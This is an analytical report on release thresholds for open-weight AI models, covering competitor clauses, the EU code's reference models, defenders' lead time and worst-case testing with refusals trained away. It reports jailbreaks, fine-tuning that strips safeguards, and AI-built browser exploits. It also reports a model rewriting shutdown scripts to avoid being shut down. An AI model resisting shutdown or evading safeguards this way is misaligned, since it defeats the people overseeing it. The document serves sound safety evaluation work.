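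The fixed line is most useful before anyone crosses it. Once a comparable model is public, refusing further releases may achieve little against misuse. It is then better to reduce the risk in other ways, such as screening DNA orders. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which means starting before the line is reached.

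### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

A release in July 2026 shows how a developer applies a relative threshold. Thinking Machines, the company led by Mira Murati, published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision. Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly considered whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It used three kinds of test:

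- **Internal tests.** Staff tested the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects and their ability to apply it, their responses to harmful requests, and their handling of text, images and audio in 17 languages. The results were in line with other open-weight models.
- **Outside tests.** Four organisations had early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.
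- **Fine-tuning.** The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests for weapons and hacking. These versions also remained comparable to existing models.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. But it described a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient", because a model can increase harm without being more capable than its predecessors. If it is easier to run or customise, or accepts images and sound where earlier models took only text, more people may be able to use an ability that was technically already public. The company considered this and decided that Inkling didn't meaningfully broaden access, since people could already download models that were at least as strong in the dangerous areas.

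This comparison was more careful than one based on test scores alone, and the fine-tuning makes it more convincing. For a model well behind the frontier, the conclusion is probably right. But the method would have been less reassuring for a stronger model, because Thinking Machines didn't say how much added risk would be material and set no fixed limit on total risk. Within about two months of Inkling's release, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities. A developer using the same comparison after that could have justified publishing a much more dangerous model than Inkling.

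A comparison on release day also leaves out what other developers will do with the model. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Open models therefore help produce their successors, which later become the baseline for new releases.

The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models come closer to the frontier. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one release stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready.

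### What companies may do when a rival releases first

Companies that keep their models restricted also use relative thresholds to decide how strong their safeguards must be. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

The clearest clause, which OpenAI added in April 2025, says it may relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The rewrite of OpenAI's framework that Constantin reported may change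 these conditions.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

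The other companies include the comparison in different parts of their policies. Google DeepMind may reduce its protection against theft for a model that isn't meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. Microsoft compares the help a model gives with the help from currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares it with the help from public research and tools such as internet search.

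Meta's 2025 test went furthest, placing a model at the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two models could each make the same attack possible, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

The argument for these clauses is the same as the one about capabilities that are already public, but applied to safeguards instead of publication. Strict safeguards take time and money, and they achieve less if an attacker can use a different model. Writing the exceptions down also has some merit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which judged an earlier 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy as a whole, preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it wouldn't keep.

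Williams and colleagues object on practical grounds that a company would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, which outsiders can rarely establish. Overestimating the rival model's abilities, or underestimating its safeguards, would give the company a false reason to relax its own safeguards. They also compare the company to an airline, which could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more people.

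An open-weight release is the easiest trigger for these clauses because anyone can download the model and test it, and everyone knows that users can strip its safeguards. A release that seems to add little risk by itself could therefore lead several companies to weaken safeguards on more capable models. The usual comparison leaves out this effect, but any resulting harm would belong in the estimate for the open release too.

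### The European code's reference models

Relative standards can work well if the reference is safe. For example, European transport regulators require new systems to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This is sensible for trains because existing trains are acceptably safe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal obligations, follows similar logic. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, if a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on a particular systemic risk, independent outside evaluators don't need to test the new model for that risk. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents.

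The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risk acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to compare the two models. It can assume it knows enough about its own models, but for anyone else's it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. This rules out most comparisons with a competitor's restricted model, although the companies' own clauses allow them.

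To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference from the reference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The requirement on safeguards is the hardest for an open release to meet. If a hosted reference model was acceptable only because of its safeguards, a model with the same abilities and downloadable weights doesn't qualify.

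The code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, so some drift is possible. It limits the drift by requiring a full assessment of any newer reference model. A model that skipped parts of that assessment because it resembled an earlier one arguably can't serve as the reference for the next, which would prevent a developer from building a long chain of small increases. The exemption for models that predate the code offers weaker protection against drift, because those models didn't need a full assessment.

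The code has a simpler rule for protection against theft. A developer need not apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A comparison with public models makes most sense here, because an attacker would gain little by stealing such a model.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risk is unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. This is workable for a hosted model, but if the weights are already public, the developer can't undo the release after a bad result.

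## What defenders gain when restricted models are ahead

A threshold tied to the best restricted model lowers the risk only if defenders use the time before unrestricted models catch up to prepare. If nobody prepares, a seven-month lag delays the harm by seven months without reducing it.

### How a lead can lower the risk

The case for a head start has four steps:

1. A developer tests a new restricted model and discovers a dangerous ability, which warns everyone what unrestricted models will probably be able to do later.
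2. The developer gives vetted defenders access, and they use the model to look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
3. The people responsible for the weak systems repair them, and users install the repairs.
4. An unrestricted model with the same ability appears, and attackers who use it find fewer weaknesses left.

In one example of how this should work, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers repaired it before Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made the discovery public in April. Someone who finds the same flaw today with a downloaded model can use it only against machines whose owners haven't updated.

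*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the developers with the most computing power usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Smaller developers can then afford what only the largest could afford before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the largest developers get better models for the same money, the performance effect. By the time a medium-sized company can train a model with some dangerous ability, the leaders probably have a better one.

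If this is right, defenders who work with the leaders keep an advantage even after the lag ends, because they still have the stronger model. The advantage shrinks if a technology approaches a ceiling, where further investment barely improves it. Pilz and colleagues note that even then, the leaders can run more copies of their models or run them faster.

Restricted models won't always be ahead. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small laboratory could build a dangerous specialised model like this before any restricted model had the same ability. Developers can also miss an ability in their own model, and then nobody gets a warning. The lag between restricted and unrestricted models also ends once any developer with a capable model publishes its weights,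 long before ordinary users could afford to train such a model.

### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that society should put more effort into adapting to advanced AI, alongside attempts to control what models can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner applied this idea to the lag. She was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards.

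Toner objects that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs a lot of enriched uranium. If the amount needed fell every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI is like this imaginary case, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

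Toner therefore treats the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting a capability before any model has it, because preparation can then start earlier. The preparations don't have to involve AI. For hacking, Toner's examples include training the operators of power and water systems and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack.

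Fixed thresholds may not be a permanent solution, because no release rule can contain a capability once it becomes cheap enough for many people to train from scratch. A fixed threshold can still delay wide access to the capability, and the value of that delay depends on how fast defenders work.

### A simple formula for the head start

Suppose that defenders halve the number of remaining weaknesses every h months, and that the lag is L months. The share of weaknesses left when the unrestricted model arrives is:

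share left = 2^(−L/h)

The table uses AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability. The halving times, h, are invented. The last column shows the lag needed to leave only a tenth of the weaknesses, about 3.3 times h.

| Time to halve the weaknesses | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Lag needed to leave 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10 months |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 20 months |
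| 36 months | 93% | 87% | 10 years |

The lag matters most when defenders fix weaknesses quickly. If they halve the number of weaknesses every three months, shortening the lag from seven months to four doubles the number attackers find. If halving takes three years, the same change makes little difference because most of the weaknesses remain either way. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If defenders had used that time fully, the delay would have cut the remaining weaknesses by about 11% with a three-month halving time and 1% with a three-year one.

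The lag in the formula must also include only the time defenders spend working. If they need three months to get access and organise themselves, a seven-month lag gives them only four months of work.

Several things are missing from the formula, and they don't all point the same way:

- **An attacker may need only one weakness.** If a company's network has ten serious flaws and each has a 20% chance of surviving, the chance that none survives is only about 11%. With a 40% chance each, it is below 1%.
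- **Some attacks need several weaknesses at once.** If an attack depends on two particular flaws and each has a 20% chance of surviving, the attack still works only 4% of the time.
- **Programmers keep adding flaws.** If they add 100 a month and defenders halve the stock every three months, the number settles at about 430, and a longer lag can't push it lower.
- **Progress slows down.** Defenders probably fix the easy cases first, and some machines never get an update.
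- **Defenders may fix the wrong flaws.** Repairs help only if attackers would otherwise have found and used the same flaws.

### What Project Glasswing found and what was fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of the idea. It began on April 7, 2026, with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

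Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. The partners' work can also protect those without access to the model, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

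Defenders had less time than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 appeared in August. Although one release doesn't refute a forecast about many companies, attackers need only one model they can download.

Repairs are harder to count. Partners such as Microsoft can fix their own products without telling Anthropic, so outsiders can't see most of what the partners did with their 10,000 flaws. Anthropic does keep a public ledger of the flaws it finds and reports itself in open-source software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reported that the ledger had 37,966 entries on November 2, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since early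 September.

The German technology site KIberblick checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard. Its *Glasswing* (2026) accepts the count of 217 but finds that it understates how many flaws were fixed, because maintainers had published fixes for 629, often without the ledger entry changing.

| Anthropic's open-source findings, November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
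| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. The new service lets projects request unreviewed reports. This avoids the wait for review but leaves the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers.

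Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If that had taken seven months, since April, the halving time would be about three years, the slowest row in the earlier table. That estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the reports were only weeks old. VulnCheck counted 2,736 findings as public in early September. If all 629 repairs came from those, the halving time would be about 19 months. That is probably still too long, since few of those reports had been out since April either, but the error would have to be large for the true figure to be three or six months.

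The raw counts may also exaggerate the danger. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours in May checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. Only one was real, and it was minor. KIberblick also reports an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. If many of the unrepaired flaws are trivial, leaving them alone is sensible.

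VulnCheck makes a similar argument using data on attacks. It traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. But the low number could also mean that defenders' head start worked, since people had repaired many of these flaws before attackers could use them.

Organisations that control their own software can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though some of these were probably minor. A company that can find a flaw, write the repair and install it without asking anyone avoids most of the wait, and the halving time is likely to vary more between organisations than any average suggests.

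The head-start argument depends on different searchers finding the same flaws, and the ledger contains some evidence that they do. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If other people are finding the flaws independently, attackers with a good enough model probably can too.

Waiting to publish a flaw is riskier when others are more likely to rediscover it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and is a response to the greater chance of rediscovery. A shorter deadline also means that more flaws are still open when their details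 are published. If maintainers halve their backlog every three months, half of the flaws are still open after 90 days, but about 79% are open after 30. The policy helps only if the deadline makes maintainers work faster, or if attackers would have found many of the flaws anyway in the 60 days between the old and new deadlines.

### When a published fix helps the attacker

In an open-source project, anyone can read a fix as soon as programmers add it to the public code, but users don't get it until the next update. During this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to learn about a flaw that most users' software still has.

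Exploiting the gap used to take rare skill or access to a restricted model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it. They designed the experiment to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, the model received only information public on the day of release. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor.

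GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, although the researchers described it as a security exercise.

The tests ran in an offline copy of the environment, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) confirm in *The Epoch Brief*, so the results show what the model could build, not how many real users an attacker would reach. The $1,000 excludes preparation, which brought total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. A real attacker might need less than that, but starting from nothing would take more than $1,000. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. They think a stronger model or better instructions might change that, and they make no claim about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall.

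Even so, the experiment shows that repairs create a risk once an unrestricted model can read them. If the next update is a week away and an attacker needs two days to build an attack from the repair, all users are exposed for about five days, and those who put off updating are exposed for longer. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, which is fast compared with most software. Bogaart and colleagues point out that phones and routers have patch gaps too.

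A repair is safest if users install it before the unrestricted model arrives. Defenders who still have a backlog then must publish each remaining repair when attackers can use it against users who haven't installed it. This work was already hard in October 2026, when a wave of serious disclosures strained the people who respond to attacks (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

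Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to install, and releasing them sooner. Keeping them private won't work forever, because models are getting better at working out what changed in a program even when its code isn't public. Mythos has already done this with Windows. In the Firefox work, the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. Fixing one flaw that many attacks share can do more good than fixing dozens that nobody would use.

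### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

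The first step of the head-start argument has worked well here because the developers found the danger before releasing the models and told the US government first. The remaining steps depend on how long unrestricted models take to catch up, which estimates put at three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculates a lag of three months for general ability. Seven months is the top of the range for hacking that both AISI and Barry give, the latter in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If the lag is counted from the announcement, unrestricted models would reach the same ability between early March and early July 2027.

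A company that switches at the end of June would finish a few days before a seven-month lag ends, but almost four months after a three-month lag ends. Everyone else who relies on the old standards has to switch too, and most organisations have less expertise than Anthropic and OpenAI. To move 90% of affected systems within seven months, the number still using the old standards would have to halve about every two months, or every four weeks if the lag is three months.

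An average lag may be a poor guide to this case. Researchers measure the lag between models' release dates, and these models haven't been released. If the companies keep them private for a long time, an open-weight equivalent might arrive later than July. A discovery in mathematics may also depend on a model's best work, which average test scores don't capture. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

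There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. Other researchers now know that there is something to find, which justifies a longer and more expensive search. A mathematical method can also leak, unlike a general skill. If someone publishes it, attackers may no longer need an advanced model to use it, which would end the lag immediately.

Organisations should probably plan for the short end of the range, because switching a few months early does far less harm than switching a few months late. If the weaknesses affect encryption, some of the damage may already be irreversible, since a new standard doesn't protect messages that someone recorded under the old one.

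### Where defences take years

The formula's last row, with a halving time of three years, is closer to the situation in biology. A new vaccine needs design, trials in people, manufacture and distribution. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed exceptionally fast, took most of a year, longer than any of the lags above. AI may shorten the design stage, but it can't do much to reduce the time needed to watch volunteers for side effects.

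A vaccine also removes less of the danger than a software repair does. A software flaw is gone once everyone has repaired it, but an attacker who knows that people are immune to one virus can choose another. Defenders may not be able to make up for this with a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They think that in biotechnology, the spread of a capability may be an unacceptable risk however far ahead the leaders are, and they want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities early.

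For capabilities like these, a relative threshold would do little good unless it required restricted models to be many years ahead. No lead that long exists, so in practice the threshold would work like a fixed one.

Some other biological defences are quicker. Toner lists stockpiles of protective equipment, screening of DNA orders, better monitoring for outbreaks, and drugs that work against many viruses. A government that has already decided to buy masks can do so within months, but a broad antiviral could take much longer than a vaccine against a known virus.

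Some defences against hacking are also slow. A browser can update itself within days, but a power station's operators may run the same equipment for decades and can't always stop it to install a repair. Toner acknowledges that overhauling security at such companies might be extremely difficult. A threshold for hacking ability that assumes repairs as quick as a browser's would therefore be too high if the goal is to prevent long power and water outages.

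Toner's best answer to slow defences is to start building them before any model has the dangerous capability. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. If defences take three years to halve the weaknesses, starting a year before the restricted model arrives cuts the share of weaknesses left after a seven-month lag from 87% to 69%. No plausible delay in publishing weights would cut it as much, but starting early requires governments to pay for defences against something no model can yet do. Toner also warns that the buffer could still be too short if AI advances very quickly and several new dangers arrive together, and doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against loss of control.

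## Testing the model without its safeguards

A release threshold should apply to the most dangerous version that anyone makes from a model's published weights, because defenders will have to cope with that version. It usually doesn't exist when the developer decides whether to publish, so testers have to build it themselves or estimate what it could do.

### Served, downloaded and modified

The same model can reach people in three forms: served behind the company's filters and monitoring, downloaded with only its trained refusals as a safeguard, or modified by a user who has trained it further to stop refusing and perhaps to get better at one dangerous task.

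Which version of a model to test depends on the harm. A business that downloads a model for office work has no reason to remove its safeguards, so testers looking for accidents or loss of control should start with the model as released. Someone planning an attack will want a version modified to remove them, whether they modify it themselves or get a copy from someone else, so testers looking for misuse should start with that version.

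Ordinary tests tend to understate what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, because a model that refuses a question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of open-weight models had been judging possible harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker wouldn't use that version.

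Testers may also try less hard than an attacker would. Suppose a model completes an attack in 1% of independent attempts. A tester who allows ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and they call a result "under-elicited" if it falls short of what a determined user could get.

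### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled adversary with strong training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could train an existing model further but couldn't build an equivalent one from scratch. Anyone who could build one would have little need of gpt-oss. The team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which most attackers don't have.

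The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They left out self-improvement, the other area OpenAI's framework tracks, because the model was far from the framework's High level in that area and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

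The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's restricted model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas, so a modified gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 was probably below High too.

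| Test of the modified gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
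| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

A test of the released model can be misleading. On the written questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. The modified version beat the experts. But even after targeted training, it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where the expert benchmark was 54%.

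Modifying the model made much less difference to its hacking ability. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training on 264 puzzles improved its score on professional-level tasks by less than the margin of error.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from downloadable models, without significantly advancing the frontier. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they express this as a belief that the net new harm from the release is limited. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

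That conclusion seems well supported for a comparison with other open-weight models. The team gave gpt-oss far more help than its rivals, none of which they modified, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The study is weaker evidence about the fixed threshold. By then OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The modified gpt-oss was about equal to o3 on the outside tests, but that doesn't show how far it is below High.

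### What a test on release day can't show

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its weights are published. Wallace and colleagues gave the model only basic tools, a browser and a command line, and acknowledged that other researchers had gotten better results by dividing work among several agents. Many of the model's failures in the hacking tests had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Better software around the model might correct some of these faults without changing the weights, so its practical hacking ability could rise after release.

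AISI had similar difficulty interpreting its tests of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June 2026. In simulated network attacks, the model matched the restricted Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. This matters for a release decision because outside software can probably make up for poor planning more easily than for missing skill.

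Wallace and colleagues also tried several ways of improving the model's results by using more computing at run time. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer didn't improve the biology scores, and having it choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly with hacking. Repeated attempts helped more. The team estimated that with 367 attempts at each professional puzzle, the model would solve 75% of them at least once.

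An attacker can search a downloaded copy of a program for flaws and fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but the same failures on a live network would probably give the attacker away. So the value of extra attempts depends on the target as well as on their price, which is likely to fall. If running the model becomes ten times cheaper, 367 attempts will cost about what 37 cost on release day.

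Cheaper training similarly lets more groups modify the model. If a modification costs $4 million at release and the cost halves every year, it will cost $500,000 after three years. The study's adversary also used fairly small training sets, which contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and didn't try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone with better data might produce a more capable model on the same budget.

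OpenAI's test was still much more demanding than counting refusals, and Thinking Machines later made modified versions of Inkling for the same purpose. But any such test gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, for a particular budget and date, so the developer has to leave room for later improvements.

### What is lost when someone downloads the model

Comparing a model with and without its provider's protections shows how much a hosted service depends on them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this comparison. The tests covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance, but had no part in designing the tests and could not revise or veto the findings.

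In tests for loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with them. The guardrails don't come with the weights, so someone who downloads them, even for an ordinary purpose, gets a model with the higher rate unless they add their own protections.

Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, and advised caution in interpreting the results. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or might treat the shutdown as a puzzle to get around, so neither rate is a good forecast of what it would do in real use. The difference between the two rates is probably more reliable than either rate, provided the model recognised the test about equally often with and without guardrails.

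The evaluation also tested the model against attackers who adapted their prompts to get around its refusals. Under these attacks, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so a downloaded copy probably loses the most protection there.

Concordia AI judged the model less capable of harm than the best open-weight and restricted models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. These findings describe the model roughly as a person would download it. Because Concordia AI used the model only through DeepSeek's programming interface, it didn't test what the model could do after further training. DeepSeek's December policy requires testing without guardrails before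 open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), but a determined user could do more than remove the guardrails.

Some models have weaker safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed two restricted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by just a few months in these areas. An attacker would hardly need to modify GLM-5.2 for tasks like these, and testers can see its ability without refusals getting in the way.

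Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The model is well protected when customers use it, but the unfinished test provides almost no information about how dangerous the model's weights would be if Anthropic published them, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. To measure that danger, outside testers would need a version without refusals, which only the developer can provide before a release.

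A developer may have tried to make a model safe even if the model's refusal rate is zero. The released gpt-oss had extensive safety training, but it never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks either. Models tend to refuse when the harmful purpose is obvious, and many such tasks look like legitimate exercises. Tests of deliberate evasion are more informative, and Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did badly on those too. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

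The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2's weights itself instead of going through Z.ai's service. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on short technical tasks, including some in which the model had to change its approach after a first attempt failed. An ordinary downloader would have the model in this same form, but a well-funded attacker could train it further.

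Safeguards on hosted models can fail too, which narrows the gap in risk between hosted and downloaded models. According to The Next Web, when FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it discovered hundreds of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, known as universal jailbreaks.

### Safeguards inside the weights

More capable models could be safe to publish if their protections could survive modification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews two main ways to attempt this. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the finished model to forget that material or to resist tampering.

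According to the review, a user can undo the safeguards of any model with enough further training, so the realistic aim is to make this too much trouble. How long the protection lasts therefore depends mostly on how much an attacker spends. Bengio and colleagues report a tenfold advantage for data filtering. If ordinary refusal training costs $500 to undo, a safeguard ten times stronger costs $5,000. That would put off a casual user, but the adversary in OpenAI's study had at least $1 million. Once one such group publishes a modified copy, everyone else can use it.

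Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can give durable protection when it removes data about whole fields of science or engineering. Filtering works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for changing a model's general inclinations, such as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. One filter they describe used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but threw out many harmless documents.

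They count gpt-oss among the failures. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a restricted model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been reduced this way. Once both had stopped refusing, their biology scores were about the same. This is a fairly weak test of filtering in general, because a model can learn a lot from the remaining half. But it does show that a developer's claim to have reduced dangerous data is no substitute for testing the model.

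Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering, or whether they could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material that passes every filter. A result from a small model could therefore overstate how well filtering will work for the most capable models, for which a release threshold matters most.

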